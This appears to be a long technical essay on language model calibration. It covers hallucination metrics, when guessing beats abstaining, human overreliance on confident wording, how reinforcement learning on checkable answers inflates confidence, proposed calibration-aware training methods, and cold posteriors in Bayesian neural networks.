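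The hallucination rate doesn't use the model's confidence, so it doesn't measure calibration error. A model that answers every question with 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that answers only when it is right, but reports 50% confidence each time, has a hallucination rate of zero and a calibration error of 0.50.

Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. That is roughly right, but some wrong answers are not guesses, since a model that has learned a common misconception may be almost certain of it. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as correct. So Astra's 59% could reflect overconfidence, a willingness to answer at low confidence, or both.

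The firm also combines accuracy and errors into a score from −100 to 100. A score of zero means as many correct answers as wrong ones, so the scoring corresponds to $L = 1$ and a threshold of 50%. The firm's broader Intelligence Index, an average over nine tests, weights the two separately, with 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate.

That weighting makes the threshold depend on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets half the questions right and is wrong on half of the rest. An extra answer raises its index score only if it has more than about a 67% chance of being right. If the model gets 60% right and is still wrong on half of the rest, the threshold rises to about 77%, because there are fewer questions it doesn't get right and each error is a larger share of them. This leaderboard therefore discourages weak guesses, unlike the benchmarks that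 score only accuracy.

### When a wrong guess is cheap

Outside a test, the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the consequences of the error. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up what an acronym stands for with misstating how much weight a lift can carry. A model that is equally confident in both answers might reasonably guess at the acronym but abstain on the weight limit.

A guess is also cheap when someone can test it. Suppose an error that nobody notices costs 9 points, while one that a test catches costs 0.1, for the time to try again. If the test catches 95% of errors, the average penalty is

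$$0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 9 = 0.545$$

and the threshold falls from 90% to 35%. A programmer with a good set of tests should want a model to propose a fix that has a 40% chance of working. A patient asking about a dose, with no way to check the answer, should not want a guess at those odds.

The threshold depends heavily on how many errors the test catches. If it catches only half, the average penalty is 4.55 and the threshold is 82%. For most factual questions, the only test is the user, who has to decide whether to look the answer up.

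### Whether people notice uncertainty in the wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how the wording of an answer affects that decision. They first asked GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included examples of confident and hesitant answers to get the models to express how certain they were. Annotators, and classifiers trained on their labels, sorted these expressions of certainty into weak, moderate and strong.

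Across the five languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. Each Llama model was about equally accurate whatever wording it used. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, so its wording gave some indication of whether an answer was right.

For the second part, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The table shows how often they relied on strongly worded replies. The last two columns multiply that rate by the share of strongly worded exam answers that were wrong, to estimate how often a person would accept a false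 answer.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | False answers accepted, GPT-4o | False answers accepted, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 7% | 25% |
| French | 55% | 9% | 34% |
| German | 62% | 10% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 12% | 55% |

The Japanese results show that more hedging doesn't always protect users from overreliance. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were weak, as is common in the language. But the bilingual participants relied more on every type of expression, including the weak ones, in Japanese than in English. A phrase that signals real doubt in English may be mostly politeness in Japanese, so a word-for-word translation doesn't convey the same confidence.

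These estimates are rough because they combine error rates measured on exam questions with reliance measured on geography questions. The participants also saw only the start of each reply and lost nothing by trusting a wrong one. People might check more carefully when a mistake would hurt them.

Ordinary chatbot use may be riskier than it appears from the table. Models rarely express uncertainty unless asked, and Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to trust a plain statement even more than an emphatic one. Users therefore have little reason to check a low-confidence guess that a model states plainly. Adding "I'm not sure" can reduce the harm from an error while still giving the user an answer, if the user takes the phrase seriously.

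### Errors that later steps build on

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching for files, editing code and running commands. Later steps may depend on an early mistake, so an unnoticed error can do more harm than it would in a single answer.

Small amounts of overconfidence compound in the same way. Suppose an agent is 99% confident at each of 20 steps but is right only 95% of the time, and the task fails if any step is wrong. Its confidence implies an 82% chance of finishing correctly ($0.99^{20}$), but the true chance is 36% ($0.95^{20}$). Overconfidence of 4 points per step becomes 46 points over the whole task. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents can correct some mistakes when a command or test fails, so their actual success rate depends on how many errors produce a visible failure.

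For an agent, the alternative to guessing is usually to check, by looking something up or asking the user. Suppose a check takes as much work as $c$ steps and always finds an error, while an unnoticed error wastes the $m$ steps that depend on it. Checking is worthwhile when $(1-p)m > c$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{m}$$

If a check takes one step and 20 later steps depend on the result, the agent should check whenever it is less than 95% sure. If only two later steps depend on it, the threshold drops to 50%. An agent can therefore be sure enough to go ahead near the end of a task but, with the same confidence, need to check at the beginning.

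An overconfident agent will skip checks that it needs. If 20 steps depend on an answer and the agent is 99% confident in it, the expected loss from going ahead is only 0.2 steps, so the agent doesn't check. If it is actually right 90% of the time, it loses two steps on average, twice as many as checking takes. Using confidence to decide when to check also requires confidence values that vary, which the chat version of Qwen3-4B in the previous section lacked.

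Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. If such a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold for acting is 99% confidence. Few evaluations can show whether a model's confidence is reliable at that level. In a hundred trials, an agent that is right 99% of the time makes about one error and one that is right 95% of the time makes about five, so chance can easily hide the difference.

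Common tests of agents do little to encourage caution. Kalai and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software problems, gives a wrong patch the same score as a response that admits uncertainty. Some newer tests let models decline to answer. For example, the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis combines a tool-calling test from NVIDIA with multiple-choice questions that include this option.

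## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers affects calibration

Developers often train models to reason using problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. In the simplest version, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a response receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, compares several responses to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are right. If a right response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each right response is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Standard GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and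 the tokens of below-average ones less likely.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence of $q$, the expected reward is $p$ whatever $q$ is, so the model gets the same reward whether it says "I'm certain" or "this is a guess". "I don't know" gets no reward, so the training encourages guessing, just as accuracy-only benchmarks do.

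### What happens to confidence during training

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition mathematics. The model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

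Whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose faster than confidence. Ma and colleagues rely instead on a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, this error can never be larger than the ECE, yet both reported values are. The researchers may have averaged over only the overconfident answers, in which case those answers became more overconfident.

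Token probabilities are also an awkward measure of confidence for long solutions. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* that perplexity is not directly comparable to a probability of being correct. The rise from 0.88 to 0.98 is good evidence that the model's responses became more predictable, but weaker evidence about confidence calibration. When Ma and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence, training lowered the ECE from 0.435 to 0.372, but AUROC also fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so the stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones after training.

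Three other studies tested models both on questions like those in training and on other subjects. The table's first row comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the second from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and the last two from *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). Each cell shows the figure before and after training on correctness alone.

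| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3 → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 45.4 → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 51.4 → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Llama-8B | 33.2 → 59.5% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 46.0 → 40.5% | 0.44 → 0.53 |

After training, accuracy and ECE add up to at least 0.93 in every row, so the models were stating close to 100% confidence nearly every time. On questions similar to the training data, accuracy rose towards that confidence and ECE fell. On other subjects, confidence rose while accuracy barely changed or fell, so ECE rose. The damage to calibration is therefore easy to miss in tests that resemble the training data.

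A model can maximise its expected reward by putting all its probability on one correct response, but it gets the same expected reward by spreading the probability over several correct responses. Ma and colleagues use the first fact to argue that overconfidence is built into the objective, though they acknowledge the second in the full proof in their appendix. A model that always answered correctly wouldn't be overconfident even if it put all its probability on one response. Overconfidence appears when a model concentrates its probability just as much on questions it gets wrong.

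### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues keep the reward for a correct answer and subtract a Brier penalty for misstated confidence. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p\,\bigl[1 - (1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

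The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true probability. That expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance. The model therefore doesn't have to trade accuracy for calibration under this objective.

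Without the reward for correctness, a model that honestly reports its chance of success $p$ would score $-p(1-p)$ on average, but it could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Keeping the reward but replacing the Brier penalty with log loss brings the problem back. An honest report then scores $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer scores higher. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

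Since $p^2$ is never negative, a model still has no reason to abstain. It should guess and label the guess as one.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without a Brier penalty on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. On the standard questions, accuracy was 62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without it, while the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 with it and 0.37 without it. When they trained on mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% with the penalty and 72.9% without it, and the ECE was 0.10 and 0.26. On other subjects, the penalty improved calibration, but calibration stayed poor. The model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.21 on those subjects with the penalty and 0.46 without it.

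The improvement came mainly from the reward, though the prompt also helped. The model trained only on correctness had an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA, and asking it to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced this slightly, to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

### Why accuracy can fall anyway

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the Brier reward lowered accuracy more. Qwen3-8B scored 56.5% on the five mathematics tests with this reward, compared with 60.4% under ordinary GRPO. Asking for a confidence number may explain part of that gap, because adding the request to the prompt lowered the GRPO model's score to 57.4%.

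Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between the gradients of the two aims, that is, the directions in which each would change the model. Let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to a response. For one question, let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ its average confidence and $\ell(c,a)$ the calibration loss. The inner product of the two gradients, in a suitable metric, is

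$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

If the model is overconfident, the derivative is positive. If its confident responses are also right more often, the covariance is positive too, so the inner product is negative. Intuitively, the model can lower its average confidence by giving confident responses less often, but those responses are the most likely to be right.

This argument concerns gradients at one moment in training and does not change the optimum found in the $p^2$ calculation. Even when the inner product of the two gradients is negative, some update direction improves both aims unless the gradients are exactly opposed.

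The proof also treats accuracy as a fixed target, although accuracy is what the training changes. Suppose half of a model's responses are right with 0.9 confidence and half are wrong with 0.7. Average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.50, a gap of 0.30. If the right responses become 60% of the total, average confidence rises to 0.82 but accuracy rises to 0.60, so the gap shrinks to 0.22. For squared error, including this effect changes the inner product to

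$$2(c - a)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr]$$

The covariance equals the variance times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference is less than 1 in any overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the whole expression is positive. Raising accuracy therefore also improves calibration, as it did on the similar questions in the table above.

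The Brier reward has a different weakness, which shows up when confidence is low. If a right and a wrong response both state confidence $q$, the right one earns more by

$$1 - (1-q)^2 + q^2 = 2q$$

Under the plain reward, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is always 1. Under the Brier reward, it is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.1 at 5%, because at low confidence the penalty is much larger for a right answer than for a wrong one. A model that accurately reports low confidence on hard problems therefore learns little from its rare successes. Dividing by the standard deviation, a step Damani and colleagues left out, restores the scale but also magnifies chance differences in stated confidence.

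If this matters in practice, the losses should be largest on the hardest tests. In Ma and colleagues' results, the Brier reward lowered scores by 0.2 points on MATH500, 5.1 on AIME 2025 and 9.7 on AIME 2024. These results fit that pattern, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, and a 9.7-point drop is about 12 answers out of 120.

### Later changes to the training

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the two parts of a response separately. It rewards solution tokens only for correctness, and confidence tokens for closeness to a target halfway between the response's own result (0 or 1) and its group's accuracy. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, about the same as GRPO, with an ECE of 0.128. Merging the rewards again lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised the ECE to 0.258. This result supports separating the rewards more strongly than the gradient proof does.

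DCPO's confidence reward uses absolute error, so it is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of the responses in a group are right and the model can't tell which. The targets are 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the model minimises its expected error by stating a confidence of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

Wang and colleagues try to improve discrimination instead of the level of confidence. They measure confidence by the average log-probability per token, $s_i$, and note that GRPO's update can be written as a sum over pairs of responses:

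$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\,\nabla s_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i<j} (R_i - R_j)(\nabla s_i - \nabla s_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses and $\bar R$ is their average reward. Every pair of a right and a wrong response is pushed apart equally hard, however far apart they already are. The implied loss can therefore improve while the ranking gets worse. If the right response's lead over the wrong one grows from 1 to 10 in one pair and falls from 1 to −1 in another, the total lead rises by 7, but the second pair is now in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues prove that optimising this loss doesn't guarantee a better ranking. They don't prove that the ranking must get worse, but in their GRPO runs it steadily did as accuracy rose.

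CAPO (April 2026) gives more weight to pairs of right and wrong responses that are ranked in the wrong order, and less to pairs that are already well separated. It also ignores right responses to which the original model assigns very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it assigns very high probability, since they may be nearly correct. On AIME 2025, the chance that a right response outranked a wrong one to the same question was 0.79 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.78 and 0.63. CAPO's accuracy on six mathematics tests was similar to GRPO's or higher. SimKO, an earlier method in the same comparison, lost about 12 points on one contest.

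*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a September 2026 paper on how models express confidence, reports that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before reinforcement learning. A model cannot learn from numbers it never states, because the gradient on each number is proportional to the probability of stating it. If a model states "0.95" in 99% of cases, the total gradient over all the numbers is at most 0.02. It could be as high as 0.5 if the model split its reports evenly between two numbers.

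The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Each answer's confidence target is the average of its correctness and the model's success rate on that question. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at each target value. The model learns confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Adding this stage to five existing methods improved calibration and slightly raised average accuracy in every case.

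In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduce CREDO, which adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. It uses their relative probability as the confidence instead of sampling a number. This value varies smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent can train it directly. On mathematics, CREDO gave an operator 372 usable thresholds for abstaining, compared with 22 for DCPO.

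CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve its answers. It gives more weight to responses whose result differs most from that confidence, such as confident mistakes or correct answers given with low confidence. In single runs with Qwen3-8B, CREDO's accuracy on mathematics was 75.3%, compared with 71.7% for GRPO. Without the weighting, CREDO's accuracy was 72.1%, so most of the gain came from the weighting.

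Lee and Lee's RL-ARC (October 2026) asks for a second number, the model's confidence in its reasoning. It extends the Brier reward by penalising a difference between the two numbers when the answer is right, and penalising confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. These terms reward understatement. If both have a weight of $\lambda$, the best confidence to state in the answer is

$$q = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda\,p(1-p)}$$

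For a 60% chance of being right and $\lambda = 0.5$, that is 54%. Some of RL-ARC's improvement on unfamiliar subjects may therefore come from lower confidence overall, which helps any overconfident model.

The table compares accuracy on mathematics within each study. The tests differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The CREDO figures come from single runs, and the correctness-only ECE in the DCPO row comes from token probabilities.

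| Method | Model | Correctness only | Brier reward | Method | ECE, correctness only → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.25 → 0.13 |
| CREDO | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 68.2% | 75.3% | 0.17 → 0.09 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 67.2% | 0.32 → 0.09 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 → 0.18 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 → 0.15 |
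| RL-ARC | Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 → 0.25 |

Compared with training on correctness alone, the plain Brier reward lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.4 points in five rows and raised it in one. Even on one model, Qwen3-8B, its effect ranged from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 3.9, so the details of training seem to matter as much as the reward. The newer methods matched or beat correctness-only training in three rows but fell short by 0.3 to 2.8 points in the RL-ARC rows.

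### Whether overconfidence helps accuracy

Correcting a model's overstated confidence doesn't appear to remove the accuracy gains, which suggests that the overconfidence didn't cause them. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that leave the answers unchanged. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge the answers of a model trained only on correctness. Accuracy stayed at 63.0% because the answers didn't change, while the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Fan and colleagues trained a small add-on to read confidence from a GRPO model, and got an ECE of 0.106 at 70.2% accuracy, close to the 71.7% of their ordinary GRPO run.

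Better calibration does not seem to require lower accuracy, even for Llama-8B, where the Brier reward lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. RL-ARC recovered 4.6 of those points and had a lower ECE than the Brier reward (0.25 against 0.29). If there were such a tradeoff, the better-calibrated model should have been less accurate.

Sharpening, which concentrates the model's own probabilities, makes a single sampled response more accurate when the model's most likely answers are right, so some of the rise from 0.88 to 0.98 may well have helped. But sharpening can't explain the whole accuracy gain. Damani and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 0, where merely rescaling the next-token probabilities changes nothing, and training still raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 points. DCPO and CREDO add a better confidence report without requiring the model to spread its answers out again. The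 evidence therefore suggests that concentrated probabilities contribute to part of the accuracy gain and that overconfident reports only accompany it.

All these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen family, and trained them mainly on mathematics and code. The Brier derivation holds for a model of any size, but the measured losses in accuracy may not carry over to other models. In Fan and colleagues' single runs, the Brier reward raised accuracy by 3.4 points over GRPO at 1.7 billion parameters, made almost no difference at 4 billion, and lowered it by 3.5 points at 8 billion. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's average accuracy across five tests by 4.5 points, while DCPO didn't lower it. The plain Brier reward might therefore reduce accuracy more in larger models, though a few runs on one model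 family aren't enough to establish a trend. Leading commercial models are also trained for much longer, with a mixture of rewards.

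## Whether some miscalibration is a useful inductive bias

Every learner has an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Perhaps a habit of trusting patterns more than the evidence warrants is one of the biases that let language models generalise, and some overconfidence is the price. The argument has four premises:

1. To generalise, a learner must give probability to things it hasn't seen.
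2. Its data often cannot separate the true ones from the merely plausible ones.
3. Committing to a pattern beats hedging when the pattern holds.
4. Training the commitment away would make the model generalise worse.

Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print. Two papers from 2025 support the first two premises. The best evidence for the third comes from research on Bayesian neural networks, but most of those researchers treat their finding as a fault to explain. The only support for the fourth is a warning.

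"Commitment" can mean preferring one answer to the others, which a calibrated model can do, or giving that answer more probability than its success rate justifies, which is miscalibration.

### One mechanism behind good and bad inferences

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) studies what models infer from facts they learn in fine-tuning. If the training text says that several people live in Paris and speak French, and that Raul lives in Paris, the model infers that Raul speaks French. If the text instead pairs people's countries with programming languages, and Raul's compatriots code in Java, the model tends to infer that he does too. The paper attributes both inferences to "out-of-context reasoning", in which the model links two things that occurred together in training, whether or not one causes the other.

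The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using invented names for people. Each association had five pairs, such as five cities with a language for each. The training text gave the first half of the pair for everyone but the second half for only 20% of them. For each remaining person, they ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model assigned to each. The table shows the average rank of the answer that the pattern predicts, where 0 is the top.

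| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that could identify the five candidates of the right kind, but ordered them at random, would average 2. The models did better than that in 17 of the 20 cases with an arbitrary association, sometimes after only four examples per pair. They learned the true association far more reliably, probably because it agreed with what they had learned in pretraining.

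To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention layer. Its value and output matrices always act as a product, so one can either train them separately or replace them with a single matrix. Both versions can represent exactly the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly in the experiment, but only the version with two matrices extended the pattern to new people.

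The difference comes from which of the many perfect fits gradient descent finds. With one matrix, it favours a small Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries), so any entry that the training data don't constrain goes to zero. The entries linking Raul to languages are all unconstrained, so all the languages tie. With two matrices, gradient descent favours a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which tends to be smaller when the matrix is built from a few shared patterns. Raul's entries then resemble those of other people in Paris.

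Suppose that, for each city, the training data give the language of $m_{\text{train}}$ people and omit it for $m_{\text{test}}$. Scale the scores so that every correct training answer leads every alternative by at least 1. Under some regularity conditions, the predicted language of a new person then leads by at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\; 1\right\}$$

In the toy task, with 20 cities and one known speaker for every three unknown ones, the lead is at least 0.58 and doesn't depend on whether the pattern is real.

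This lead also becomes near-certainty if training continues. Once a model fits its data perfectly, it can keep lowering its log loss by multiplying all its scores by a larger number. With 40 possible answers, a multiplier of 10 gives each training answer a probability of at least 0.998 and each inferred answer at least 0.89. A multiplier of 20 raises the figure for inferred answers to 0.9996. Nothing stops these probabilities from rising past the rate at which such patterns hold for new people.

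### Confident completions in toy models

The short position paper *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions* (Wong, 2025) broadens the link between generalisation and hallucination. It describes a table with a cell for every possible three-word sentence. Training fixes only the rows that begin with a pair of words from the corpus. The model has to fill in the rest, and having few parameters pushes a small model to reuse patterns.

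Wong counts "artifacts", which are sentences outside the training data whose last word the model predicts with a probability of at least 0.95. A one-layer model trained on 400 random datasets produced 5 to 20 artifacts per training sentence. In a second test, 165 models of different sizes learned the same 29 sentences from a vocabulary of 44 words. Smaller models produced more artifacts, but even the larger ones produced more than ten per training sentence, or at least 15% of the 1,907 word pairs not in the training data.

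A model trained on sentences about mice eating cheese might complete "mouse eat" with "cheese", which a user would probably accept. With the same arrangement of words in data about siblings, the model might call a father and son siblings. The two cases are mathematically identical, so Wong concludes that only further data or an outside standard can tell them apart.

Both papers support the first premise, which is close to true by definition. The second premise also holds for arbitrary facts, where it already follows from Kalai and Vempala's theorem, and for patterns that the data neither confirm nor contradict. But it applies only to a particular body of data, because adding corrections, labelled errors or more examples can separate true completions from false ones.

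Wong acknowledges that the paper has no proofs and only toy experiments, and that nobody can count artifacts in a full-sized model by checking every possible sentence. A completion with a probability of 0.6 can be a good generalisation but falls below the threshold for an artifact, so the experiments can't show that generalising requires near-certainty.

### Why a shared mechanism doesn't make overconfidence useful

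Neither paper measures calibration. Huang and colleagues report ranks, which would be the same whether the model gave its top answer a probability of 0.3 or 0.999. Wong counts confident predictions but doesn't measure how many are true.

An example shows the difference between the two meanings of commitment. Suppose three learners see many patterns, each of which held in every training example. Each new case has five possible answers. The pattern's answer is right 80% of the time, and otherwise the other four are equally likely. Each learner gives the pattern's answer a different probability and splits the rest evenly among the other four.

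| Probability of the pattern's answer | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy of one sample | Average log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

The learner in the top row spreads its probability evenly, as Huang and colleagues' single-matrix model does. It is calibrated but has learned nothing from the pattern. The learner in the middle row is also calibrated, and it generalises as well as the data allow. Raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.99 doesn't improve greedy accuracy, and it makes the log loss worse.

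As with sharpening, the extra confidence helps only a user who gets a random sample instead of the top answer.

Good and bad inferences share a mechanism, so a model that never extended a pattern would lose both. This doesn't show that a model has to overrate the patterns it extends. The deliberate miscalibration that Miao and Kearns tested doesn't show that overrating is necessary either, because it reduced falsehoods by moving probability to statements known to be true.

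The third premise is correct as stated. When the pattern holds, the bold learner's loss on that answer is 0.01 and the calibrated learner's is 0.22. When it fails, their losses are 5.99 and 3.00. By the second premise, though, the learner can't tell which case it is in. The bold learner has the lower average loss only if patterns hold more than 93% of the time, and in that case the calibrated learner's confidence of 0.80 was too low.

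### When a sharper posterior predicts better

Something close to this happens in Bayesian neural networks. Ordinary training finds one setting of a network's weights. A Bayesian network instead keeps a distribution over many settings and averages their predictions. Bayes' rule gives that distribution, the posterior, as the product of a prior $p(\theta)$ over weights and the likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ of the data. A temperature can then sharpen it:

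$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the posterior from Bayes' rule. A "cold" posterior has $T$ below 1. At $T = 0.1$ each observation counts as if it had occurred ten times, and as $T$ approaches zero the posterior concentrates on the most probable setting. The formula is the same as for the power distribution with $\alpha = 1/T$, but it sharpens a distribution over networks rather than responses.

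Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that cold posteriors, those with a temperature $T$ below 1, predict better. They tested image classification on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. At $T = 1$, the image network classified about 88% of test photographs correctly, against 92% for ordinary training. Lowering $T$ below 0.1 improved its predictions a great deal, and even at $T = 0.0001$, averaging networks sampled from the posterior predicted better than a single network trained the ordinary way. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

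Cooling also lowered the expected calibration error and the Brier score on both tasks, so the sharper posterior was better calibrated than the standard one. The result therefore doesn't show that overconfidence works better than the right amount of uncertainty.

Wenzel and colleagues also ran a control in which they generated the data from a small network drawn from the prior, and the best temperature was 1. Theory predicts this, because no other posterior can do better on average when the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood. So if cooling helps, something in the assumptions or the computation must be wrong.

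### What might be wrong with the standard posterior

Label noise is one candidate. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors expect far more labelling errors than clean benchmarks contain. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, show how large the mismatch could be. Take an image with $C$ possible labels and suppose that, before seeing its label, every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. After one observation of the label, the average probability of that label is only $2/(C+1)$, which is 2% when there are 100 classes. With a temperature, the figure becomes

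$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

The figure is 50% at $T = 0.01$ and 91% at $T = 0.001$. If nearly every label is correct, the figures at lower temperatures are more realistic. The calculation leaves out the prior over weights, which could make a real network more or less confident.

Benchmark builders make the mismatch worse when they keep only images on which several people agree. Kapoor and colleagues summarise Aitchison's argument that a label on which $H$ people agreed has the likelihood $p(y \mid x)^H$. A standard model counts the label only once, so raising its likelihood to the power $H$ would restore the missing evidence.

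Data augmentation has a similar effect. Image networks often train on flipped and cropped copies of each picture. If the likelihood averages the log-probabilities of $K$ copies, each copy counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. With five copies and ten classes, the same calculation gives the correct label of each copy an average probability of 12%, compared with 18% for a full observation. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the usual likelihood with one that directly represents the expected label noise. At $T = 1$, it performed as well as or better than cold posteriors, even with augmentation.

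In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior much more accurately, without augmentation. On CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as more than 60 million passes of ordinary training. At $T = 1$, their averaged networks classified 89.6% of the photographs correctly, against 83.4% for ordinary training under the same conditions. On the film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log loss, while colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. When they turned off augmentation in the original code, the cold posterior effect disappeared.

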